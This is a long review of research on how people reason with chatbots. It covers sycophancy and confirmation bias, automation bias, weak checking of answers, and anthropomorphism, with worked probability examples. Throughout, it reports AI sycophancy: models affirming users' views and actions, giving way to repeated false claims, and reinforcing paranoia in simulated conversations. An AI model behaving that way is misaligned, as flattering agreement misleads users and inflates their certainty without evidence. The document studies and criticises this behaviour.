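Cheng et al. (2026) found that when users ask for personal advice, AI models affirm what they have done 49% more often than people do. This comparison does not require measuring users' beliefs. A model can affirm a user who asked a neutral question and hoped for criticism.

The diagnosis example shows why such agreement misleads. Suppose the AI agrees with the woman 80% of the time whether or not she is right. Its agreement is no more likely if she has a cold than if she has an allergy, so she should remain 60% sure. If she mistakes the AI for an independent source that is right 80% of the time, she multiplies her odds by 4 and becomes 86% sure. If she asks three times in different words and treats each answer as a new opinion, her odds become 1.5 × 4³ = 96, and she is 99% sure. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only mistake is treating the AI's agreement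 as independent evidence.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes this argument formally. A user who updates by Bayes' rule on evidence chosen to fit a wrong hypothesis becomes more certain of it without getting closer to the truth. The paper tests this with a task in which people try to discover a rule with an AI's help. For example, the rule might be "any three increasing numbers" and the user's guess "even numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, both fit the guess. An example such as 1, 5, 9 would show that the guess is too narrow.

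Dewey Labs' *Why does AI always agree with you* reports an experiment with 557 people. Of those who used an unbiased AI, 29.5% found the answer, compared with 5.9% of those who used a sycophantic one. People using standard ChatGPT did no better than people using an assistant explicitly instructed to be sycophantic. The task is hard even with good evidence, since about 70% of people using the unbiased AI still failed. Because participants were randomly assigned, their own confirmation bias can't explain the difference between the groups, which leaves the AI's examples as the cause.

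### How agreement could build up

Confirmation bias and sycophancy could reinforce each other as a conversation goes on:

1. A user who suspects a colleague of excluding them asks, "Why is she freezing me out?"
2. The chatbot accepts the premise and suggests that the colleague feels threatened.
3. The user takes this as support and mentions an unanswered email, but not the coffee they had together on Monday.
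4. The chatbot now has more evidence of exclusion in front of it and less reason to question it.

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a conceptual review, calls the result "artificial confidence", meaning certainty that comes from the structure of the exchange rather than the quality of the evidence. It also argues that users often stop asking questions once they get a fluent and coherent answer. They may then miss an error that another question would have exposed.

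Sharma's second experiment is the best evidence that a chatbot's slant affects what people ask next. Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 more people to use a chatbot that leaned either towards or against their view, and compared them with the 75 people who had used a neutral chatbot in the first experiment. Confirmatory querying was 43% with the agreeing chatbot, 16% with the neutral one and 12% with the disagreeing one. The neutral group took part earlier, so the fairest comparison is between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, where the gap is large.

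Some of those extra questions may not come from a bias in the user. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities, apparently accepting an offer from the chatbot, which is an ordinary way to continue a conversation. Researchers could separate bias from the effect of such offers by analysing the first question on its own, since people write it before they see any answer.

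The agreeing chatbot also moved attitudes 0.27 points further in the direction people already leaned on the six-point scale, but the difference from the neutral group just missed the usual threshold for significance. People who used the disagreeing chatbot noticed its slant, but those who used the agreeing one did not rate it as reliably more biased than the neutral group rated theirs. Users are therefore less likely to suspect bias in a chatbot that reinforces their views.

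Larger experiments have compared ordinary and sycophantic chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who leaned towards opposite answers and had no chat were about 0.80 apart on a 0-to-1 scale of certainty. An ordinary chat brought them about 0.07 closer, and a sycophantic chat pushed them 0.12 further apart. The narrowing is uncertain. When the analysis allows for differences between tasks and people, it shrinks to 0.05 and is no longer statistically significant, while the widening hardly changes.

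A chatbot that supplies good evidence for a user's view gives them a reason to be more certain, so separating validation from information would help explain a rise in certainty. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments with 3,285 people in total, who rated their agreement with a political position and their certainty before and after a chat. In the third experiment, some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts, and others only validated or disagreed. If certainty rises just as much without facts, the increase has no basis in evidence.

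### What simulated users can show

Dohnány and colleagues simulated the feedback loop between user and chatbot by having one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play a chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations. The user began by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and the chatbots followed one of six styles, from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

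Paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one (a coefficient of 0.374), and the user's paranoia predicted the chatbot's (0.450), after controlling for how paranoid each side had already been. If we read the coefficients as rating points, a one-point rise in the user's paranoia raises the chatbot's by 0.45 points, which then raises the user's by about 0.17 points (0.45 × 0.374). The effect of this feedback alone would therefore fade. A lasting rise also requires each side's paranoia to persist from one message to the next.

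The simulation is informative about chatbots because real ones also produce text in response to what a user has written, although some of the chatbots in it had instructions to reinforce paranoia. It is much less informative about people. The simulated user is a language model, so it may pick up the chatbot's tone for the same reason that the chatbot picks up the user's. A real person might get bored, phone a friend or remember that the lunch was for another team. Using the same model as the judge adds a further risk, since it may misread both sides in the same way.

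Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can provide little evidence about human thinking, and call much of their account speculative. Two of them work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. Such cases show that the problem deserves study, but they can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusion or the person was already becoming ill when they turned to it.

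Tests with scripted users show how often chatbots agree with false claims. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which an insistent user repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Results from a report by UNESCO and University College London look more alarming. All fifteen models in one of the report's experiments eventually adopted a user's incorrect view under repeated pressure, according to *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

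The results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish giving way in a single reply from giving way at least once. If a model affirms a falsehood in 12.3% of replies, and the replies are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.123)²⁰ ≈ 93%.

At 0.08%, the chance is under 2%. A persistent user is therefore likely to get agreement eventually from some models but not from others. Someone with confirmation bias may stop at the first reply that agrees.

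### The chatbot people prefer

People can also avoid disagreement by choosing a chatbot that agrees with them. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes how Hall and Hart tested this preference with 438 people. Each participant picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

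People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart take this as a sign of greater mental engagement. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Longer replies may also mean that people were defending themselves, which takes more words than agreeing. Someone who writes three paragraphs on why their partner is wrong has engaged with the challenge but may not have considered it fairly. People can also feel that they have learned something when they haven't. The result about liking is more straightforward and suggests that companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable.

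Experiments have produced conflicting results on how similar ordinary chatbots are to sycophantic ones. Hall and Hart found them similar, and they were also similar in the rule-discovery experiment, but they had opposite effects on certainty in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The experiments used different models and tasks and measured different outcomes. An ordinary chatbot might validate someone's feelings about a relationship but correct them on a question of fact.

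### When chatbots change minds

Some conversations with chatbots weaken people's existing beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. A language model summarised the belief, and participants rated how strongly they held it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human. The conversations reduced belief despite the AI label.

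This is strong evidence against the idea that people with firm beliefs ignore a chatbot that disagrees. But the chatbot had an advantage because it could respond to the particular evidence each person gave. Participants had also agreed to the conversation. Someone at home who believes the same theory may never ask a chatbot to argue against it, and may close the window if it does.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports the opposite effect of the AI label. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking to either an AI or another person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against their initial position. People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to an AI. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, so arguing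 with it may have seemed pointless.

The topic may explain the difference, since few people care deeply about when others exercise, while someone who believes in a health conspiracy may distrust the companies that build AI. Tomaino's result also doesn't show that people reason better with a chatbot. Participants produced fewer counterarguments, and the model would have argued against their view whether it was right or wrong. Such users are easier to persuade with bad arguments as well as good ones.

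### Is it a bias to discount a chatbot that disagrees?

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT tried to move people from a misconception about economics to the view that most academic economists hold, with instructions not to invent evidence. Trusting a biased chatbot less is reasonable, and even someone who does so because of a false warning of bias is responding sensibly to bad information.

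Most users have no warning and no record of the chatbot's accuracy. They can still learn something about its reliability from whether it agrees with them. Suppose a man is 90% sure of a fact. He thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good source, right 90% of the time, or a useless one, right half the time. A good source would disagree with him in

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of cases, and a useless one in 50%. If the chatbot disagrees, the probability that it is a good source falls from 50% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50) ≈ 26%. If it agrees, the probability rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 62%. He should therefore trust an agreeing chatbot more, which is what the readers in the citations experiment did. Their lower ratings for disagreeing answers do not prove that they were biased.

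But by the same reasoning, the disagreement should also lower his confidence in the fact from 90% to about 79%. If he stays at 90%, he has used his belief to dismiss the chatbot and ignored its answer as evidence against that belief. This error can be detected by comparing his confidence in the fact before and after the disagreement, but not from a rating of his trust in the chatbot.

Sycophancy makes a chatbot's agreement weaker evidence that the user is right. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 70% of the time when they are wrong. Its agreement should raise the man's confidence only from 90% to about 92%. Its disagreement should lower his confidence from 90% to 60%, because it is six times as likely if he is wrong (30%) as if he is right (5%). A user who enjoys a flattering chatbot's praise and dismisses its rare objections is giving more weight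 to the weaker evidence.

Experimenters could test for confirmation bias by first letting users learn how reliable the chatbot is. Participants would see it answer 50 neutral questions, with the correct answers shown afterwards, and estimate how often it is right. It would then agree or disagree with them, at random, on a question they care about. Users who believe the chatbot is right 80% of the time should treat it as equally reliable in both cases. If they treat it as 80% reliable when it agrees with them but 55% reliable when it disagrees, the difference is hard to explain except as confirmation bias.

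## Automation bias and trust in an answer because a machine gave it

Automation bias can mislead even users with no opinion to defend, when they accept a chatbot's answer instead of checking it themselves. Researchers first studied this bias in aircraft cockpits, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output despite contrary information that they saw or could have found. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

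Chatbots mostly lead to errors of commission, because people use them to get answers. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that she doesn't need a visa, and she books her flight without opening the embassy's website, which says that she does. Errors of omission arise when people ask a chatbot to check something. A tenant might ask it to list the unusual clauses in a lease and sign without reading the rest. If the list leaves out a clause that lets the landlord raise the rent every month, the tenant will miss it. The experiments below all test errors of commission, so we know much less about what people miss when a chatbot reviews a document for them.

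### Trust, reliance and stereotypes

Writers on chatbots often use several related terms as if they meant the same thing.

| Term | What it is | The traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: expecting the chatbot to be right and being willing to depend on it | She says the chatbot is reliable |
| Over-reliance | A behaviour: following the chatbot when it is wrong | She books without getting a visa |
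| Automation bias | One possible cause of over-reliance | She lets the chatbot's answer replace a check she could easily have made |
| Machine heuristic | A stereotype of machines | She thinks a computer must be more objective than a travel agent |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's answer even when it is better than the alternative | She ignores a correct answer and goes with a friend's guess |

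People's ratings of how much they trust a chatbot are weak evidence of how they use its answers. Someone can trust a chatbot and still check what it says, or distrust it and follow it anyway because they are in a hurry.

Definitions also vary. Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, describe automation bias as relying too much on automated systems compared with one's peers. To test for that, an experimenter has to give some people the same wrong answer attributed to a human. Passerini and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as disregarding correct information that conflicts with one's previous beliefs, which is hard to distinguish from confirmation bias. They also suggest that early disappointments and inconsistent answers discourage people from using LLMs, and they consider it extremely difficult to predict whether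 a given user will rely on a model too much or too little.

### Measuring reliance

The most common measure of over-reliance is

share of wrong answers followed = wrong answers adopted / wrong answers seen.

It includes people who would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. To exclude them, an experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the chatbot's and calculate

harmful switching = people who change from right to wrong / people who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer.

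If a chatbot contradicts 40 people who started with the right answer and 14 of them change their minds, the rate of harmful switching is 14/40 = 35%. But committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to give it up, so this measure may understate the chatbot's influence on people who ask it straight away.

How often people agree with a chatbot overall says little about bias. In an invented example, a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Three users treat its answers differently:

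| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Agreement | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 |
| Rejects ten answers at random (average result) | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 82 |
| Rejects only the ten wrong answers | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 100 |

Two of the users agree with the chatbot equally often, but their scores differ by 18 points. The user who follows every answer does better than the one who rejects answers at random. If she would have scored 60 alone, following every answer also improves her score a lot. She followed every wrong answer, but that shows a bias only if she had a practical way to spot them.

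### Wrong answers to puzzles that people can check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose answers participants could check for themselves, like the bat and ball. In that puzzle, the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the total would be $1.20. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles; 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

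| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better guide. A wrong chatbot reduced accuracy by 45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 points, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If an unused chatbot has no effect, the drop on the puzzles where they did consult it was

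14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

On those puzzles they rejected the wrong answer 20.2% of the time, so they solved at most 20.2%. Without the chatbot they would have solved at most 20 + 27 = 47%. The wrong advice therefore made them miss at least 27/47, or more than half, of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved. They could have checked the answers using only simple arithmetic.

Even so, the chatbot helped on average. It was right about half the time, and people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles (the average of 71.0% and 31.5%), compared with 45.8% for those without it. They were also more confident, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3, and their confidence did not reliably fall as they faced more wrong answers.

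In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants asked for advice and it was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious in general. But they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show whether one or both helped.

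People who reported more trust in AI followed more wrong answers. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have influenced their trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the second.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a limited task, such as a multiplication, but keep control of the reasoning. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the user stops deliberating altogether rather than making a particular error. Their theory adds AI as a "System 3" to Kahneman's two systems. According to Wharton (2026), they argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and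 deliberation do, but seven puzzles cannot establish so broad a claim.

Other researchers have adopted the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies it to students who spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less after generative AI became available. The paper argues that calculators and spreadsheets caused no such decline because students still did the reasoning themselves.

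Results like these don't show directly whether people stopped thinking, because someone who considered ChatGPT's explanation and found it convincing would give the same wrong answer as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. An experimenter could tell the two apart by having the chatbot sometimes give an explanation that plainly contradicts its answer. People who accept the answer anyway have probably not read the explanation closely.

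The puzzle experiments also had no group that received the same answers from a person, so they show that people follow a chatbot's wrong answers, but not that people do so because a machine gave them. Tomaino's experiment on matters of opinion did vary whether people believed they were talking to an AI, and those who believed it were more easily persuaded. A similar comparison with puzzles would show whether this belief matters when there is a right answer.

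### People who stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI affects people's decision to answer at all. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would invent answers. The model's answers were almost always wrong.

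In the first experiment, people could put each question to the live model. In the next three, they could ask to see an answer the researchers had saved from it. In the last experiment, the saved answer appeared automatically. Some participants in three of the experiments earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

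| Experiment | People | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved answers | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: saved answers, confidence ratings | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: saved answers, repeated reminders of the money | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: answer appears automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

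When no money was at stake, people with AI advice were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The effect appeared whether people asked for the advice or were shown it unprompted, which matters because search engines now often show AI summaries that users didn't request.

But is it a mistake to stop saying "I don't know"? Without money at stake, a wrong guess costs nothing, so there is no reason to decline. With money, the expected gain in cents from an answer that has a probability p of being right is

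10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is positive only if p is above 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Given that confidence, answering made sense. In fact, they were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, which leaves 81% wrong and an average loss of 6.4 cents per question. Without AI, the average loss was about 1.3 cents.

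People with AI were overconfident. With no money at stake, they rated their confidence at 75.9 but were right 10% of the time. People without AI rated theirs at 29.6 and were right 28% of the time, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy.

Following the advice could have been sensible delegation to a tool that participants had reason to think reliable, because they didn't know that the advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was usually wrong, but whether it is sensible to trust a source depends on what people have reason to believe about it, as Collins argued about the model that was right 85% of the time in practice. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on most subjects can't easily guess that one will get a question about a turtle wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three newer models, all three failed on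 the hardest question but were often right on the others, so following them would often have helped. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people are just as likely to stop declining to answer when the advice is usually right.

The effect of the money is better evidence of bias. The advice was the same with and without it, but when money was at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in the third experiment) and were right more often (16% instead of 11%). They seem to have had some doubts that they acted on only when mistakes were costly. The improvement was small, but the payments were small too.

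These results look like the opposite of egocentric discounting, in which people give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues note this contrast and conclude that the AI must have led some people to replace right answers with wrong ones, since people who had it gave fewer right answers than those who didn't. But many participants may not have had a first answer, and some who would have guessed correctly may have consulted the AI without guessing first. An experiment that asks for an answer before showing the AI's could measure how many people abandon an answer they already believe.

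### Stereotypes about machines

In the positive form of the machine heuristic, people assume that a machine is more objective or accurate than a person, which could make them accept a wrong answer. The heuristic also has a negative form, in which people assume that a machine is mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. That assumption could make them reject a right answer.

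In interviews by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues, a dozen people showed the positive form with Bing Chat and none did with Google, which suggests that the chatbot format matters. A clear example is the participant who said of Bing Chat, "This technology knows everything. What do I know compared to it?" Other quotations the researchers give as examples fit less well. One participant, who "just really trusted it," expressed trust, and another, who never thought to open the sources, described a failure to check, but neither said anything about machines being objective.

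The contrast with Google may also be partly due to what participants were judging. Google sends people to pages that other people wrote, so they naturally talk about authors and websites when asked about trust, whereas Bing Chat writes the answer itself, so they talk about a machine. Most participants had little experience with generative AI in the summer of 2023, and people who have since caught a chatbot making things up may hold a different stereotype.

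Liao and Sundar tested the negative form in *Chat but Verify* (2026), a preregistered online experiment with 477 people. They combined a more or less conversational chatbot style with four ways of offering a check on the chatbot's answers. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared set, received false information, and rated how credible it was. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

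People trusted the more conversational chatbot more, which Liao and Sundar attribute to a weaker negative machine heuristic. If they are right, the conversational style may have removed a poor reason for doubt. A chatbot's inability to detect emotions is irrelevant to whether ginger cures cancer, but a user who dismissed the claim for that reason would still have reached the right conclusion.

The published abstract gives the direction of this effect but not its size. With about 238 people for each style, a difference of about

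1.96 × √(1/238 + 1/238) ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

would be enough for statistical significance, so the effect could be small. A higher average rating also does not mean that most people believed the claim about ginger. They may only have found it slightly less implausible.

The explanation is less certain than the effect on trust. An earlier conference abstract by Liao and Sundar, with the same design and number of participants, attributes the higher trust to social presence, the sense of being with another person. Both explanations may be correct, but the experiment varied only the chatbot's style, not participants' beliefs about machines. To test the stereotype, the researchers could first show some participants evidence that chatbots can judge emotions well, then see whether a conversational style still increases trust.

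Stereotypes may also matter more for some messages than others. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared misinformation corrections from a person, an AI and a combination of the two. Some corrections cited evidence and others appealed to authority. AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority, but less so among people with strong machine heuristic beliefs. A chatbot that appeals to authority may therefore persuade mainly people who already think machines know best.

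### Does a chance to check help?

The health experiment compared four versions of the check: no check, a small warning icon, a button that people had to click before continuing, and a button that they could ignore. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not help, and that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the people who could ignore the button clicked it.

The compulsory button provides stronger evidence than the voluntary one. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so their lower trust could have caused the click. If trust also fell when everyone had to click, prior scepticism can't explain the drop. But the chatbot gave every participant false information, so anything that made people more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. If some of the chatbot's answers had been true, the experiment could have shown whether the buttons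 helped people tell true from false or just made them trust everything less.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people searching for information kept relying on a chatbot even when they had tools for checking its answers. Some users always checked and others never did. A warm style made people agree more often with incorrect answers. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though this may be because careful people are more likely to consult them.

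Checking can also fail because people check the wrong thing. Half of the participants observed by Dabran-Zivan and colleagues opened the sources that Bing Chat cited, while on Google everyone consulted at least three sources. Those who opened Bing Chat's sources mostly wanted to see whether it had summarised them faithfully. This check was not enough, because Bing Chat had picked the sources itself and a faithful summary of a bad source is still wrong. None of the participants asked Bing Chat what evidence supported a claim or whether scientists agreed, although the researchers had shown them how in an earlier session.

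People may believe a chatbot's error even when they have good sources to check it against. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, researchers planted two false statements about symptoms in ChatGPT's answers and supplied web sources with them. Most people still believed the false statements. Vague wording was part of the difficulty, so a tool that marks the specific source sentence contradicting the chatbot might work better than a list of links.

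### When the chatbot is usually right

The main objection to calling any of this a bias is that relying on a usually correct source is rational. Shaw and Nave grant that surrender can be the best policy when the system is better than the user. They also had to instruct ChatGPT to give wrong answers to their puzzles. The objection gets stronger as models improve, because following them leads to fewer mistakes.

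MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks and found them 21% more accurate at spotting fake news when a chatbot helped them. The article also warns that people may lose skills they no longer practise, a harm that isn't visible in any single answer. It cites a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer on their own. Even so, someone who will always have the chatbot to hand may reasonably accept that loss.

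As models improve, rejecting right answers also becomes a bigger problem than following wrong ones. In the first puzzle experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the right answers they asked for and followed 79.8% of the wrong ones. At those rates, with a chatbot that was right on 90 of 100 puzzles, they would reject about 7 right answers and follow 8 wrong ones. With 95 right, they would still reject about 7 but follow only 4. Above about 92% accuracy, they would reject more right answers than they would follow wrong ones.

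The share of wrong answers followed can therefore rise while users become better off. If someone follows 6 of an old chatbot's 10 wrong answers, then switches to a new one that gives one wrong answer in 100 and follows it, the share rises from 60% to 100%, but the number of errors falls from six to one.

The reply to the objection is that reliance should vary with the chance of error and with what an error would cost. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when

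chance of error × cost of error > cost of checking.

If a chatbot's answer about a shop's opening hours has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would waste a £4 bus fare, checking it is worth 20p of effort. If its answer about a dose of medicine has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a mistake could do £20,000 worth of harm, checking is worth £200 of effort. A user can sensibly accept the opening hours without checking, but doing the same with the dose is reckless, however good the chatbot is on average.

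Users can apply this rule only if they can tell where errors are likely. Passerini and colleagues describe a paradox in which people must already know the right answer to reliably avoid being misled. This holds for many isolated facts, such as the turtle's colour, when the chatbot states its right and wrong answers equally fluently, but it doesn't hold for every question. Someone can find that the price of the ball doesn't add up without having solved the puzzle, and users can learn which kinds of question chatbots tend to get wrong. Passerini and colleagues suggest that models should report how uncertain they are. One way to estimate this is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree.

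An experimenter could test whether people match their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy by telling them, truthfully, that it is right about 95% of historical dates and 55% of film details. Each right answer would earn 20p, and participants could pay 3p to look up the correct one. Looking up a date would add an expected 1p (0.05 × 20p) to their earnings, which is less than the fee, but looking up a film detail would add 9p (0.45 × 20p). Participants who never looked up film details would be relying on the chatbot too much, and those who looked up every date too little.

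## Anthropomorphism and whether it is a cognitive bias

People may trust a chatbot because it is a machine, but they also respond to it as if it were a person. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. Some users credited it with understanding them, even when they knew how it worked. Weizenbaum later wrote that brief exposure to the program had induced "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. The tendency to read more understanding into a program's words than is warranted is called the "ELIZA effect", a term the sociologist Sherry Turkle popularised.

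"Delusional" may be too strong a word for ELIZA's users. Turkle noticed that many of them avoided questions that would confuse the program, and concluded that they wanted to maintain the illusion. If so, they probably knew it was an illusion.

### Talking, believing and designing

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Someone who thinks a chatbot enjoyed helping them is anthropomorphising it in this sense. Writers on chatbots also use the word for talking to a chatbot as if it were a person, such as by thanking it for a recipe, and for designing one to seem human, such as by giving it a first name or making it pause before replying.

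Any of these can occur without the others. The philosopher Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, gives the example of Replika, a companion chatbot. Its makers invite users to believe it is sentient by advertising it as an "empathetic friend" that cares, but they do not believe this themselves and state on a help page that it is not sentient.

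Good manners and product design are not errors of judgement, but the sister's belief might be. The argument that such beliefs show a cognitive bias has three premises:

1. People ascribe mental traits to chatbots.
2. Chatbots do not have those traits.
3. The resulting errors are systematic.

Some writers treat it as obvious that anthropomorphism is a cognitive bias, but each premise behind that conclusion needs its own evidence. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies*, a paper on how people think about living things, places a "false positive cognitive bias" at the core of anthropomorphism, meaning that people see a human body or mind where there is none.

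### Do people think chatbots have minds?

Politeness is the most familiar evidence that people anthropomorphize chatbots, but it is weak evidence. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports that in mid-2025, 43% of AI users in 17 countries regularly said "please" or "thank you" to AI tools. One user quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* explained it as "how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". This habit carries over from other conversations and requires no belief about what ChatGPT feels. In another survey, reported in Abrahams's *Saying 'Please' to AI Could Pay Dividends in Your Career*, 55% of those asked for a reason said that politeness was the right thing to do. They may have meant that the chatbot deserves courtesy, or that people should keep up their own manners. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*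 reports that 12% said they were polite in case of a robot uprising, which may have been a joke or a precaution.

Long before LLMs, a well-known experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to a computer but denied it in interviews. *Mobile Health Interventions* describes how participants worked through a tutorial on a computer and then evaluated the computer's performance on the same machine, on a different one or on paper. They gave better marks when the computer itself asked, as people do when a colleague asks for feedback in person. However, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports the first direct replication, which found no such effect. The original result may have been a fluke, or people may have stopped treating desktop computers socially as they got used to them. If familiarity is the reason, social responses to chatbots could fade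 too.

Someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" may not believe it. Peters lists ten attitudes that could lead a person to say so. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, a member of a Replika forum may be showing loyalty to the group, and a user may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters. Someone may also treat a chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is. Only four of the ten are full beliefs, and two of those are delusions.

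### Why the measures disagree

Researchers measure anthropomorphism with questionnaires, by coding what people say or write, and by observing what they do.

| Measure | What researchers record | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Agreement with statements such as "The agent has consciousness" | People read "conscious" as "responsive", or give the expected answer |
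| Coding of language | How often people mention or imply a mind in their own words | "It thinks" is a figure of speech, or people leave out something they believe |
| Behaviour | Politeness, money entrusted to the chatbot, length of messages | Habit, caution or enjoyment |

For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. On a five-point scale, 75% then rated the chatbot as conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not human, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

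Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have prompted people to endorse traits they wouldn't have thought of themselves. That is plausible, but the low figure doesn't show that almost nobody believed the chatbot was conscious. Someone may believe the chatbot is conscious and still name its speed as what made it seem human. To find out, the researchers would need to ask people what they think consciousness is and whether the chatbot has it.

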